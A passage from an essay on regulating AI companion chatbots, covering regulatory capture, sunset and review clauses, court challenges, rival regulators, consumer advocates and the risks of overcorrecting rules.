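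As of early December 2026, no one has published an evaluation of how any companion-chatbot law has affected users. The laws in New York and California are about a year old, and JCOTS describes policy solutions in this field as "untested". A reminder that appears only after three hours would have reached few people, if any, in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, where daily use was short. States could learn much more by requiring large providers to randomly assign users to different reminder wordings and intervals, with a pause during emotional crises, and to survey them months later.

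### How regulators come to serve an industry

A regulator may also have reasons not to look for failure. The American economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A rule that is worth millions to a few companies may cost each consumer only a few dollars, so only the companies organise. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline into the American market since the board was created in 1938.

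This is regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to be lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But industry employers can also reward toughness. In a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for law firms that defend the companies it investigates had generally been more aggressive enforcers, though there were signs of leniency in some cases. AI companies pay engineers far more than governments can, so a long ban on moving between regulator and industry might leave the regulator with nobody who understands reward models.

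Dependence on industry expertise is harder to avoid. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied American rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency published its proposals, industry had contacted it informally more than a hundred times as often as public interest groups had. Officials who hear only one side's account of what is feasible may adopt it in good faith. A chatbot regulator faces the same risk if the provider supplies the metrics, the test results and the explanation of both.

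Politicians can also weaken a regulator that acts too boldly. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to young children. Advertisers and food companies opposed the proposal, Congress let the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980, and a new law stopped the FTC from adopting the rule on the grounds that such advertising was unfair. The policy statement that makes emotional harm a weak basis for an FTC case dates from the same year.

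A lenient decision does not by itself prove that an industry has captured its regulator. A regulator may go easy on a company because the evidence is weak, as it often is for chatbots. Capture theory also does not easily explain the end of its best example, airline regulation. Congress opened the airline market in 1978 although most large airlines objected, and set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which shut at the start of 1985.

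### What keeps an overseer honest

That closing date was a sunset clause, under which a rule or agency ends unless legislators renew it. A review clause only requires someone to report on the results. South Korea kept its gaming ban for ten years and abolished it in 2021 as outdated and largely ineffective. An earlier compulsory review might have ended the ban several years sooner.

The record of sunset clauses is mixed. More than 30 American states copied Colorado's 1976 sunset law within about five years, but several later dropped their reviews, which took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. A sunset clause also lets an industry end a rule just by blocking the vote to renew it. For chatbots, a sunset would suit a ban on memory, but a rule against pleading with users should stay in force unless a review finds a problem. Both rules should specify the data that providers must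 keep, so that reviewers don't have to rely on opinions alone.

When a regulator publishes its reasons for a decision, courts can test them. In 1981 the American road safety agency cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the agency had not adequately explained its decision, in particular why it had not required airbags. The government issued a new rule in 1984. The case took two years and needed a plaintiff with money. Companies can also challenge strict rules in court, which may make a regulator too cautious.

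Rival regulators can expose each other's leniency. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examined on a fixed rotation. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Such comparisons work only if the company cannot choose its supervisor. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal regulator reputed to be more lenient, a year before its collapse forced a sale. Two agencies could take turns testing a chatbot and publish both results.

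Many American states fund a consumer advocate's office to argue for households when a regulator sets electricity prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators tend to allow utilities lower profits in states with these offices. States that create an advocate may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the bank rota. An advocate for chatbot users would need technical staff and access to test results, and would have to represent people who love their AI companions as well as those who want to stop using them.

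### Correcting too much

An overseer that avoids capture can still do harm by overcorrecting. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year of isolation and stress. An update then made the companion colder and more distant. The user knew it was not human, but felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it. An evaluator who measured only hours of use would have counted this as a successful correction.

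People with the least other support may be the most exposed to such a change. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), people often turn to AI companions when their need for attachment goes unmet elsewhere. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects of a disruption are likely to vary with the person and how the disruption happens. Evaluators should therefore measure loneliness and distress as well as dependence, and report results separately for isolated users. The regulator should also decide in advance which results would make it relax a rule, just as it decides which would make it act.

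Strict rules can also strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and half as many new ones appeared, according to Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022). Losing some of those apps did no harm, but the researchers concluded that the law had also deprived consumers of useful ones. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect, and that the supplier market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. The drop in suppliers and the rise in concentration had both faded by the end of 2018.

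Age checks, yearly audits and randomised tests would take a much larger share of a start-up's income than of OpenAI's or Meta's. But Article 14 of the KIDS Act would exempt every small company, including those that run popular apps with few staff. A threshold based on the number of users, like the one in the DSA, would cover those apps and still exempt a hobbyist's experiment.
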